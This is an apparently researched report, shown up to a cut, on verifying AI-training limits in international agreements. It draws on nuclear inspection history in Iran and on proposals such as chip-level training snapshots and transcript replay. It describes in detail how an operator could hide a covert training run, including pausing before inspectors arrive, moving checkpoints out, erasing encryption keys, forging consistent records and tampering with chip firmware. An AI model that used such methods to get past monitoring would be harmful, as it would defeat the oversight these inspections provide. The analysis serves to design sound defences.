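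None of the three treaties is still in force. START I expired in 2009, and the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Both sides paused New START inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when the treaty ended in February 2026.

### Freezing a data center

At a data center, a freeze that began an hour after the notice would come too late, because the operator could replace the covert run with a permitted job in half that time and then obey the freeze. A missile base needs time to pass on orders and stop vehicles, but a data center could apply a freeze by computer almost at once. An AI agreement should therefore make the freeze start when notice is given.

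During the freeze, the operator could not stop, start or move jobs. But faults would still happen. At one every 18 minutes, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have 80 during a 24-hour notice period. The operator would need to be allowed to restart the same job after a fault, and could be required to set faulty machines aside for inspectors. A site with many customers also starts new jobs constantly, so the freeze would have to allow jobs that the operator had scheduled in advance. START I made similar exceptions, such as letting certain test bombers leave a base during a freeze.

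The operator would also have to keep all its data, including logs and old checkpoints. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A trillion-parameter run that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every 33 minutes would produce about 600 terabytes a day, enough to fill 44 large hard drives. Encryption is a bigger problem, because the operator could make all its files unreadable by erasing a 32-byte key if it had encrypted them. A ban on deleting data would have to cover keys too, and inspectors might never learn that a particular key had existed.

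Finally, the agreement would bar the operator from cutting or rearranging network links. The links between chips help show what size of run the cluster could support, and remote monitoring equipment might need the outside connection. But keeping that connection open would let the operator send out a copy of a checkpoint while leaving the original in place. A size limit like START I's would not prevent this, so the agreement would need a limit on outgoing traffic or a meter to record it.

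With a freeze, a cheater would lose training time during delays. Under the chemical weapons timetable, a 100-day run would lose about 3.6 percent of its time to an inspection of an undeclared site. If that timetable included a freeze an hour after notification, the operator would have to switch to a permitted job within that hour and keep running it until the inspectors left. The loss would rise to about 204 hours, or 8.5 percent.

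If the freeze began immediately, a careful operator would pause the run at the first warning that a team was coming. Under New START's timetable, that warning could come 36 hours before inspectors named a site. With 18 inspections a year and an hour for each restart, the operator would lose about 28 days of training a year, even if inspectors never chose its data center. But inspectors would never catch the run in progress unless they could name a data center without first announcing a trip. For that, they would have to live in the country or already have equipment at the site.

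### Proving that the operator obeyed

Satellites can watch a missile base between the notice and the inspectors' arrival, when a truck carrying a missile would be hard to disguise, but they can't detect an operator swapping one computing job for another. A list of jobs written after the notice wouldn't prove much either, because the operator could already have made the switch.

A record that started before the notice would be better proof. Every few minutes, the operator could send the inspectorate a *hash* of its job list and stored files. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number. Inspectors could later check that the operator had not altered the files since the last hash before the notice, but this would not show that the original record was true.

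An independent power meter could provide another check, because replacing a large training run with another job would probably cause a visible dip in power use or a change in its pattern. If either came ten minutes after the notice, inspectors would have good reason to question the staff. A network tap could show whether the pattern of traffic between chips changed at the same moment.

Innocent faults would also cause dips. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped about once every 2.8 hours. At that rate, an honest operator has about a 30 percent chance of at least one stop in the hour after any notice, so a single dip is weak evidence of cheating. But the chance that an honest operator would have such a stop after every one of five notices is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. Repeated inspections could therefore give stronger evidence against a cheater who always paused, if faults at the site were independent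 of one another and about as frequent as Meta's.

A cheater could avoid the pattern by switching jobs smoothly, or by causing harmless stops at other times to raise the site's normal rate of stops. Even so, a freeze on job changes after notice would give inspectors an easier violation to prove, because they would only need to show that the operator changed the job, not what the earlier job was.

### How much time inspectors have

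The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by estimating the *conversion time*, which is how long a country would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes the country has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA then sets a *timeliness goal*, a target for how soon it should detect a diversion. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

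| Material | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals are not always strict enough. A country that diverted highly enriched uranium metal just after a monthly inspection could finish a bomb's metal parts before the next one.

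For AI, the equivalent of conversion time is how long an operator would need to finish a forbidden model if it already had the chips, data and tested software. For a 100-day run started from scratch, that is 100 days. Wasil and colleagues want verification to detect a violation before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage. If other governments needed 30 days to respond, they would have to learn of the run by day 70, or sooner if a partly trained model was already dangerous.

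A cheater could shorten this time by starting from a lawful model. If an agreement allowed 90 days of training on a certain cluster, an operator who secretly continued from the final checkpoint could complete the equivalent of a 100-day run in ten more days. This is much like starting with low-enriched uranium, since most of the work has already been done in the open.

The time also depends on the agreement's limit and the size of the site. The figures in the table are for chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with 40 percent of that capacity going to useful training.

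| Limit on training operations | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 290 days | 29 days |

An AI agreement could therefore set stricter goals for larger sites, as the IAEA does for material that is closer to weapons use. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, as in MIRI's draft treaty, a site with 100,000 chips could exceed the limit within half a day. No practical schedule of visits would detect that in time, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring there.

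The IAEA also plans for *protracted diversion*, in which a country takes small amounts of nuclear material over a long period. A data center operator could likewise devote 5 percent of a site's 100,000 chips to a covert run. Those 5,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about six days, but would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors would have more time to catch the larger run, but would have to notice a much smaller gap in the site's accounts.

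### Uranium remains after a shutdown

Monthly visits can meet a monthly goal for uranium because missing material will still be missing when inspectors arrive. Inspectors measure what is in the plant and compare it with the opening stock, deliveries and shipments. Under the same assumption about waste as before, making 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment would use up nearly 600 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 percent. The operator could stop the centrifuges before inspectors arrived, but it would still have to explain that loss or fake the missing stock. The work might also leave enriched particles on the equipment, which inspectors can detect in dust samples, as they did in Iran.

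A training run does not use up its chips or data. It uses electricity and machine time, but so does a permitted job on the same machines.

A cheater has to keep the product in both cases, since a bomb needs its uranium and a covert training run needs its checkpoint. Highly enriched uranium has a known mass and gives off radiation that inspectors can measure. A checkpoint is a file, and erasing it doesn't change the weight of the hard drive that held it.

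## What a stopped or relocated run leaves behind

Iran's government altered or emptied buildings at four sites before IAEA inspectors took samples there. Samples from three of the sites still contained processed uranium, although at one of them it was two particles.

### Four altered sites in Iran

The Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, made centrifuge parts that Iran said it had never tested with uranium. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), officials kept inspectors out of one building in March 2003, saying it was a storeroom and they had no keys. Iran let the inspectors take samples five months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reported that workers had by then removed walls and repainted large areas. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched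 and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared stock.

In October 2003, Iran admitted testing centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas. It said the tests had used 1.9 kilograms of gas whose loss it had previously blamed on leaking valves. Officials also told inspectors that they had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges, but produced them a few weeks later. The source of the highly enriched particles remained uncertain. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) found it plausible that they had arrived on imported parts. The samples had exposed a false denial without proving that Iran had made highly enriched uranium.

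Inspectors reached Lavisan-Shian, a former military research site in Tehran, much faster. They asked for access on June 22, 2004, and visited six days later. Iran had already razed the site and, according to RFE/RL, removed the topsoil. Iran said the land was going back to the city after a dispute. IAEA (2004) reports that soil and plant samples contained no evidence of nuclear material, but that the razing would have made any such material very hard to detect. Inspectors did find uranium particles on vacuum equipment that had once been at the site, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012).

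The IAEA later concluded that Iran had processed uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian. In 2022 it stopped pursuing the matter, partly because so little remained to examine. A quick visit to an emptied site can also help the suspect. In an *Explanatory Note* on the IAEA's findings, Iran still cites the clean soil samples in its defense.

The longest delay was at the Parchin military complex, where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb inside a large cylinder. The agency asked to see the location in February 2012 and completed its sampling in September 2015, three years and seven months later. Satellite images from that period, described in IAEA (2015), show that workers covered the main building, replaced parts of its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area. The cylinder was gone when the agency's head entered the building.

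Iranian staff swiped the surfaces at Parchin themselves, under an IAEA procedure that the agency said guaranteed authentic samples, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Chief Confirms Integrity of Iran's Parchin Sampling Process* (2015). The samples contained two uranium particles, too few to show that Iran had used nuclear material there. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives in the building, but the samples contained no trace of them. The IAEA also bought satellite images from the summer of 2000 that supported earlier signs of a cylinder. Renovating the building could not change these images, which a foreign company had taken 15 years earlier.

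In a September 2018 speech, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, accused Iran of keeping a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad in Tehran. Iran called it a carpet-cleaning facility, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA and US Pressure Iran Over Uranium Particles at ‘Atomic Warehouse’* (2020). Satellite images showed workers scraping the ground from early November, and inspectors took samples in February 2019, five months after the speech. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the inspectors found several kinds of processed uranium, and concludes that shipping containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both.

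The IAEA thinks Iran moved some of those containers away intact in 2018, and it does not know where they went. Iran says it dismantled all of them on site. Iran has also blamed sabotage for contamination at the undeclared sites.

Traces of uranium can reveal both past work at a site and the movement of material from it. Iran demolished most of the buildings at Varamin, a small uranium-processing plant, in 2004. Inspectors first took samples there in August 2020 and still found processed uranium. The results also supported the IAEA's view that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad.

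### The 24-day limit

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other countries and the European Union was meant to prevent such long delays at suspected undeclared sites. If Iran and the IAEA couldn't settle a request for access within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to recommend a solution, either by consensus or by the votes of five of its eight members. Iran then had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days.

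The American government defended the 24-day limit by arguing that traces of uranium would last longer. Kalaye and Varamin support this argument, but it doesn't apply to work that uses no uranium. In 24 days, a data center with 10,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, eight times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

The Iranian activity most like a covert training run was computer modeling of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA concluded that Iran had done such modeling before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, although Iran denied it. Dust samples could not have settled the question. The evidence came from other governments and from published Iranian research, and some of that research matched the alleged secret studies in wording and numbers.

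### Records of a computing job

Inspectors in a data center would also depend mainly on records and people. Operators keep many records for billing, repairs and planning, even when no agreement requires them. These records may show that the chips were busy, that they worked together as one cluster, or that they trained a particular model. The lifetimes in the table are typical, and an operator can shorten many of them.

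| Record | Most it could show | How long it lasts | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler's database | Which chips worked on one job, and when | Months or years | Operator |
| Detailed readings of power, temperature and traffic | Busy chips, and perhaps a pattern typical of training | Often weeks | Operator |
| Network switch counters | Chips worked as one cluster | Until a restart or reset | Operator |
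| Management-controller log | Servers were on, and parts failed | Until the log fills or someone clears it | Operator, in each server |
| Chip error counts | A chip had faults at some point | Some last as long as the chip | Operator, in each chip |
| Data left in memory | A particular model | Until the next job, or minutes without power | Operator |
| Data left in storage | A particular model | From seconds to years | Operator |
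| Electricity bills and meter readings | The site was busy | Often years | Utility and operator |
| Internet provider's traffic records | A large transfer left or entered the site | Varies by provider | Provider |
| Repair orders and warranty returns | Particular chips were in use and failed | Often years | Operator, contractor and supplier |
| Staff testimony | Any of the three | Years | Employees |

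The scheduler's database is a good place to start because it lists each job's servers, owner, and start and end times. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, keeps these entries indefinitely unless an administrator sets a limit. If a site declared only inference, its operator would need to explain a single job that occupied 10,000 chips for three months. The job's name wouldn't prove what the job did, because the operator chose it.

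More detailed readings disappear sooner. Prometheus, a common monitoring program, deletes its measurements after 15 days by default. Under a 24-day access rule, readings from before the request would be deleted before inspectors arrived, even if nobody tampered with them.

A verifier could test the scheduler's entries by repeating part of a declared job and comparing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes doing this in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but calls this requirement "a tall order." A successful test would be good evidence that the declared job took place, but it would not show what the chips did during hours the declared jobs don't account for.

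Network switches count the data that crosses each link. Servers that handle customer requests mostly work in small groups, so similarly high totals throughout the building would suggest that the chips had worked as one cluster. But the counters give only running totals, so without dated readings, inspectors couldn't tell last week's training from a permitted job six months ago.

Storage drives also keep running totals, including hours powered on and data written. In 100 days, a run that saved 600 terabytes of checkpoints a day would write 60 terabytes to each of 1,000 drives. That total might look odd at a site whose operator claimed to do only inference, but it would look normal at a site with permitted training runs.

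### Leftover files

A surviving checkpoint would be the best evidence of all. Even a fragment could show that training had taken place if it contained the optimizer's running averages, because inference doesn't use them. With a whole checkpoint, inspectors could estimate the size of the run. Its record of progress shows how many tokens the model has processed, and a standard approximation then gives the operations:

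total operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Inspectors could compare the result with the agreement's limit, provided the operator hadn't altered the record of progress.

Inspectors would need luck to find such a file. A deleted file can remain on a hard drive until new data replaces it, but solid-state drives often clear deleted space soon afterward, and a recovered file may be encrypted. Chip memory is even less likely to hold evidence, since the permitted job that replaces a covert run will overwrite most of what the run left there.

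A relocated run could leave traces at both sites. The first might have records of a long job that stopped before finishing, followed by a large outgoing transfer. At the second, the training log would begin partway through, perhaps at step 60,000, when the model already made good predictions. Identical checkpoint files would link the two sites, much as uranium helped link Varamin to Turquzabad. But developers also move lawful runs, so inspectors would have to show that this one broke the agreement.

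### Records inside servers and chips

Each server contains a *management controller*, a small separate computer that lets technicians restart the server remotely. It also logs events such as power failures, overheating and broken parts. An administrator can clear this log, but under the usual technical standard the controller also records when it was last cleared. If the logs on 1,250 servers were all cleared ten minutes after notice of an inspection, the operator would need to explain why. Under a freeze on deletions, clearing them would be a violation.

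Recent Nvidia data center chips keep a permanent count of certain memory errors and of faulty memory rows they have replaced with spares. The counts show that a chip has had problems, but don't reliably date them or connect them to a job. The server's software logs give dates, but the operator can delete the logs. A chip's temperature history exists only if a monitoring program saved the readings. Chips that kept a protected record for inspectors would be much more useful.

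Chips also wear with use, as heat and voltage gradually change their transistors and make circuits slightly slower. Engineers have used this effect to tell recycled chips from new ones. It is poorly suited to finding a paused run, because wear depends on how long and how hard a chip ran, not on what it computed. 100 days of forbidden training would leave about the same wear as 100 days of permitted training. On a chip that had run for three years, those 100 days would be only 9 percent of its running time. Some of the slowdown also reverses when the chip is idle.

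Chip wear might help inspectors check a party's claim that its chips had stayed in storage since it bought them. Even then, the power-on hours recorded by the drives in the same servers would be easier to read. After 100 days of secret use, each drive would show about 2,400 hours too many, unless the operator had replaced it.

### Records held by outsiders

Utilities commonly record a large customer's electricity use every 15 minutes or hour. If a party claimed to have switched off a 10-megawatt data center but ran it for 100 days, the meter would show about 24,000 megawatt-hours, which would be very strong evidence of a violation. If the site had permission to operate, however, the same reading would show only that it was busy.

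Wasil and colleagues think that energy data could give a reasonable estimate of a site's total computation, but that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. It is harder to tell one kind of work from another by its power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this difficult when a state is trying to cheat, though inspectors might manage if they could briefly examine the code.

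An internet provider's traffic records could help inspectors detect a relocated run. Providers often measure a customer's traffic every five minutes and calculate the bill after discarding the busiest 5 percent of readings, which cover 36 hours in a 30-day month. A three-hour checkpoint transfer might therefore not affect the bill, so inspectors would need to ask the provider for the five-minute readings. If the operator had its own cable between the two sites, no provider would have those readings.

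Repairs also involve outsiders, since the operator would probably send some failed parts back to the supplier. Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run had 220 faults in chips or their memory. At the same rate, a 100-day run on 100,000 chips would have about 2,500, though many would need only a restart. A permitted job of similar intensity would produce similar failures, so inspectors would learn little from them at a declared site. But the failures could be very useful for finding an undeclared site, because a warranty claim might contain the serial number of an unregistered chip.

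How independent these outsiders are depends on who is cheating. A private company can't easily alter its utility's records. A government may own the utility and the internet provider, and can order both to cooperate. It has less control over foreign chip suppliers and satellite companies, as Iran found at Parchin.

### Staff testimony

Engineers may remember a run after most monitoring data is gone, and they may also have private notes or messages. When inspectors interviewed the head of Iran's centrifuge research in 2003, detailed technical reports weren't available, but the researcher could show them personal notebooks. The interview added useful detail, but Iran made the researcher available only after it had admitted the tests. Uranium samples and missing gas had already forced it to change its account.

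Inspectors can also use routine records to work out whom to question. In September 2003, IAEA inspectors reading a research reactor's operating records noticed that Iran had irradiated bismuth more than a decade earlier. Irradiating bismuth produces polonium-210, which has civilian uses but can also help start the chain reaction in a bomb. Two scientists later told inspectors that the project was about batteries. Iran couldn't find the original proposal and had thrown away some of the equipment, so the agency remained unsure of the purpose. Similarly, an old job schedule could lead inspectors to the right engineer but leave them unsure what the job was for.

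Researchers disagree about how well staff interviews and whistleblower programs would expose a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers both likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the results depend on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. Interviewers might notice inconsistent accounts. Baker and colleagues also mention the possibility of better lie detection, but warn that governments could abuse it.

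Suppose each person who knew about a covert run had a 2 percent chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one would reveal it is 18 percent with ten people and 64 percent with 50. These figures hold only if people decide independently, and a government can frighten all of them at once. It can also keep most workers from learning what the job is, since a technician who replaces broken chips needn't know what the chips are training.

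Rewards might persuade more people to talk. Wasil and colleagues cite the US program that pays whistleblowers who report securities violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customer funds. An engineer in a secret government project would face much greater dangers than a banker, and might have no safe way to contact inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews. If inspectors routinely spoke to many employees, a private conversation would draw less attention to any one of them.

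### Can an operator make all the records agree?

A well-prepared operator controls nearly all the digital traces of a run, because it owns the scheduler, switches, servers and drives and can decide before training starts which records to keep. Short notice of an inspection doesn't change this much, since the operator can prepare a false account while the run proceeds. Running a permitted job on the same chips makes the false account easier to prepare, because that job produces genuine records.

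Iran's experience gives some reason to doubt that such an account would fit the evidence. At Kalaye, inspectors could compare Iran's story with the dust, the weight of the gas cylinders and the centrifuges. Before the admission, the agency's experts also rightly doubted that Iran could have developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium gas. Similarly, a finished AI model might be too capable to have come from the training its developer declared. This would be weaker evidence, though, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

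Suppose an operator has to falsify 20 records and has a 95 percent chance of getting each one right. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. But if each of 20 honest records has a 2 percent chance of a suspicious error, inspectors will find at least one at about a third of innocent sites. A mismatch would therefore justify more questions but not prove a violation.

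Making many records match is hard for an operator who has to improvise, but much easier for a government that planned the concealment before the run began, because most of the records come from systems it controls and can be made to fit the same false story. Such a government may also learn what inspectors are looking for. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the IAEA found conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents, including questions for upcoming inspections.

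Inspectors would do best to collect outside records, such as the supplier's list of returned chips or the utility's readings, before they announce a visit. The operator then has to produce records that match evidence it may not know they have. If inspectors ask the operator first, it can adjust its story to fit what they request.

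## Sampling chips that keep their own records

The operator controls its own records, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip keep a record the operator can't change. Inspectors could then examine a random sample of chips and catch a run weeks after it had paused or finished.

In this design, *firmware*, the low-level software that controls a chip, would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a *training transcript*, a full account of each run, which inspectors could compare with the fingerprints. Governments would track chips from the factory onward so that inspectors would have a complete list to sample from.

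### The fingerprint and the transcript

During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's *weights*, or parameters. At random moments, the firmware would freeze the chip, copy that piece to the operator's storage and calculate a hash of it. The timing would be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just before each copy. The hash would go into permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, or the chip could sign it and send it to a server that the inspectors trust.

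The record takes up little space. Shavit's examples assume that each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average. At 32 bytes per hash, ten years of hashes would take up about 12 kilobytes. The hashes can't be used to reconstruct the model, so they don't reveal the operator's secrets.

The transcript contains the training code and settings, the data in the order the model processed it, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors can start from the last checkpoint before a snapshot, repeat the training up to the moment of the snapshot, and see whether they get nearly the same piece of the model as the snapshot contains. If they do, the transcript probably describes what the chip was doing, and inspectors can check whether that run broke the agreement.

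The operator also has to keep the weights behind every hash. Deleting ordinary logs can help a cheater, but deleting the weights would leave a hash on the chip that the operator couldn't explain. Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Honest operators lose files too, so an agreement would have to set a limit on unexplained hashes.

### One chip's inspection

Suppose inspectors sample a chip that belongs to a cloud company and give the company the chip's serial number. The inspectors can then visit the data center, or the company can remove the server's storage drives and ship it to a neutral site. Shavit thinks companies worried about security may prefer shipping, since it keeps inspectors out of their buildings.

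The inspectors first compare the serial number on the chip with the one they asked for. A match shows that the company hasn't secretly sold the chip. They then copy the hashes and check whether anyone has physically tampered with the parts that protect the record.

Next, the company has to account for each hash. It gives the inspectors hashes of the matching transcript, so it can't substitute a different transcript later. The weights and data go only to a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. This cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the chosen stretch of training, and reports only whether the transcript passed.

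### How many chips to check

If a covert run used a fraction f of all the chips, a chip drawn at random has a 1 − f chance of having had no part in it. If every chip in the run retains evidence, the chance that a sample of s chips misses the run is

(1 − f)ˢ

For a run on 10,000 of a million chips, f is 0.01. Inspectors who sample 300 chips have about a 95 percent chance of catching it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would need the same sample size to catch a run on 100 of 10,000 chips, because the chance depends on the share of chips in the run.

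The sample has to cover every site, because checking 300 chips in one building would reveal nothing about a run in another. It also wouldn't help much to check all eight chips in a server, since they usually work on the same job.

A chip that logs only occasionally may have no evidence yet. If it takes r snapshots a day on average, at random times, the chance that it takes none in t days is e^(−rt). The chance of missing the run becomes

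(1 − f × (1 − e^(−rt)))ˢ

The table applies this to the run on 10,000 of a million chips, with one snapshot per chip every ten days.

| Days of covert training before the sample | Share of the run's chips with a snapshot | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | About 3,150 |
| 10 | 63 percent | About 470 |
| 30 | 95 percent | About 310 |
| 100 | Over 99.9 percent | About 300 |

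More frequent snapshots would catch short runs sooner, but they would also slow lawful training. Even at this rate, a job on 10,000 chips would have 1,000 snapshots a day. If each paused the whole job for a second, the job would lose about 1.2 percent of its time. A job on 100,000 chips would lose about 12 percent.

Shavit works out f from the size of the run that inspectors want to catch:

f = operations in the run ÷ (operations per chip per day × days of training × total number of chips)

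The next table gives Shavit's figures for a 90 percent chance of detecting a year-long run on H100 chips working at full speed. In practice, chips work below full speed, so a cheater would need more of them and would be easier to catch.

| Operations in the run | Chips the run needs | Yearly sample from 100,000 chips | Yearly sample from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3, 2020) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
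| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (PaLM, 2022) | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The method is therefore practical for frontier runs but not for small ones. To catch a GPT-3-sized run among 10 million chips, inspectors would have to examine almost a quarter of the chips every year.

Shavit also estimates that looking for runs of about 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would mean checking about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty would require about 2,300 inspectors. Baker expects inspections of AI chips to cost no more than roughly what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

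If the agreement allows training up to a limit, a snapshot proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run passed that limit. Shavit's figures therefore guarantee detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, because the evidence comes from the second half of the run. To catch a violation sooner, inspectors could look for runs of half the permitted size and ask about them.

### Why pausing doesn't help

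An operator who pauses a covert run on receiving notice of an inspection stops new snapshots but can't remove earlier ones. After 100 days, each chip has taken ten on average. The chance that a given chip has taken none is about 1 in 22,000, so in a run on 10,000 chips, all of them probably hold evidence. The five-day access delay for chemical weapons inspections would do little to help the operator hide the run, provided the operator couldn't use it to tamper with the chips unnoticed.

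Moving the run makes it easier to detect. If the operator continued training on another 10,000 chips, 20,000 chips would eventually hold evidence of the run, and inspectors would need to sample only about 150 instead of 300.

Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help hide the run either. A run on 100,000 of the million chips would finish in ten days instead of 100. Only 63 percent of those chips would have a snapshot, but that is still so many chips that a sample of 46 would be enough.

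Using fewer chips for longer reduces the risk of being caught only very slightly. With 1,000 chips, the run would last 1,000 days, and inspectors would take ten samples instead of one. Their chance of catching it would fall from about 95.1 to 95.0 percent. Shavit finds that stretching a run up to a hundredfold reduces the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

The operator would know which chips had taken snapshots, because the copies arrive in its own storage. It could claim that those chips had broken and been scrapped. But it would have to say this about nearly all 10,000 chips, and Shavit expects a large loss at one owner to trigger an investigation.

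### Altered firmware and missing chips

A cheater would do better to prevent the snapshots. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. But most such attacks damage the chip, and tamper-evident packaging would make the damage easier to find. The operator would have to alter every chip in the run, so inspectors would be as likely to draw an altered chip as they would have been to draw one with an incriminating hash. The risk of tampering is also why remote reports from the chips can't replace physical inspections when the suspect is a state.

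Some attacks on firmware would leave no marks. The operator could install an old version without logging, or delay the update until just before an inspection, so chips would have to refuse old versions and prove to a remote server that they had updated on time. A manufacturer that helped the cheater by approving firmware with a hidden way to turn off logging would be harder to deal with. China might suspect Nvidia of doing this, and the United States might suspect Huawei. Shavit suggests publishing the design of the security hardware so that both sides can examine it, but this wouldn't rule out secret changes during manufacture.

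The firmware also has to find the weights, because different programs keep them in different parts of the chip's memory. It could log a copy of the running program as well, so that inspectors can later work out where the program stored the weights. A more intrusive option is to let chips run only programs that the inspectors' server has approved.

Sampling can't catch a run on chips that aren't on the list. Shavit considers new chips fairly easy to track, since in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. But millions of chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million chips to a particular company, and that it attributed 1.1 million of these to China. A covert run would need only a tiny part of the 4.5 million.

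Older chips pose a similar problem even when inspectors know where they are, because many lack the necessary security features. Shavit suggests permanently attaching such a chip to a processor that has those features and can do the logging. Some chips might also need an exemption from logging, since AI chips can run climate models and other programs that have no weights to record. If 10 percent of a million chips were exempt, a cheater could hide a training run among those 100,000.

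### Can inspectors trust the transcript?

An operator can still lie about a training run even if its chips have kept accurate fingerprints of it. It might report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce.

The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. Inspectors choose two successive checkpoints, retrain from the first, and measure

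error = distance between the repeated and reported checkpoints ÷ average distance that each moved from the starting checkpoint

If repeating a segment of training gives nearly the reported result, that suggests the reported training took place. Repeating every segment would take as much computing as the original run, so inspectors have to choose a few. Suppose a transcript has 100 segments and the operator secretly added data to half of them. Repeating five random segments would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. If the operator had changed only two segments, the chance would be about 10 percent.

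*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a test that uses less compute and can be applied to every segment. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage fades. Each checkpoint should therefore do unusually well on the data that the operator says came just before it. Inspectors can check for this pattern by testing 1 percent of the data, which takes about 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original training.

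They also make it harder to fake a history. A calculation based on the entire dataset determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one bit gives a completely different order. An operator who invents another dataset afterward would have to explain why the checkpoints don't fit the order that dataset produces.

The researchers tried the tests mainly on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. In one attack, they joined the first part of one training run to the last part of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of memorizing the earlier data. When the researchers smoothed the jump with invented checkpoints, the invented checkpoints failed the memorization test.

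Secret extra data was harder to find. The memory test missed it, because inspectors can't test a model on data they don't know about. But the weights moved unusually far in the affected segment, and rerunning that segment confirmed the deception. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could still add a modest amount of data in a few places undetected.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap. The model produces much of the data during training, so the operator can't fix its order in advance. A test that excludes this stage would miss much of the work in a modern run.

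*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that earlier methods for proving that a training run took place produced proofs that were easy to forge, and that researchers had not shown how to make these methods practical for very large models.

### Repeating a run exactly

Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that even an honest, correct repeat can therefore differ from the original, which forces inspectors to allow a margin of error. *ReplayAudit* (2026) warns that a cheater could use this margin to make many small changes to a model.

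Several recent systems fix the order of the calculations so that the results match to the last bit. *Verde* (2025) does this across different kinds of hardware, but it adds about 60 percent to the training time of a one-billion-parameter model. *ReplayAudit* got exact matches when training was repeated on matching hardware and software. *OPEN-1B* (2026) presents a small language model published with its data and checkpoints. Anyone can repeat any step of its training exactly on a single ordinary machine, even though the original training used a cluster.

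This is good evidence that inspectors could eventually check transcripts without a margin of error. But OPEN-1B's developers chose to make their run checkable, and a cheater would do so only for the run it declared. Inspectors would still need the fingerprints to find out whether the same chips had trained anything else.

A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the data involved, could remove the need for a trusted cluster. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), such proofs are much harder for training than for inference, because training is far longer and each step depends on the ones before. Shavit concluded in 2023 that these proofs were too inefficient for long training runs on billion-parameter models.

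### Recognizing training from a chip's readings

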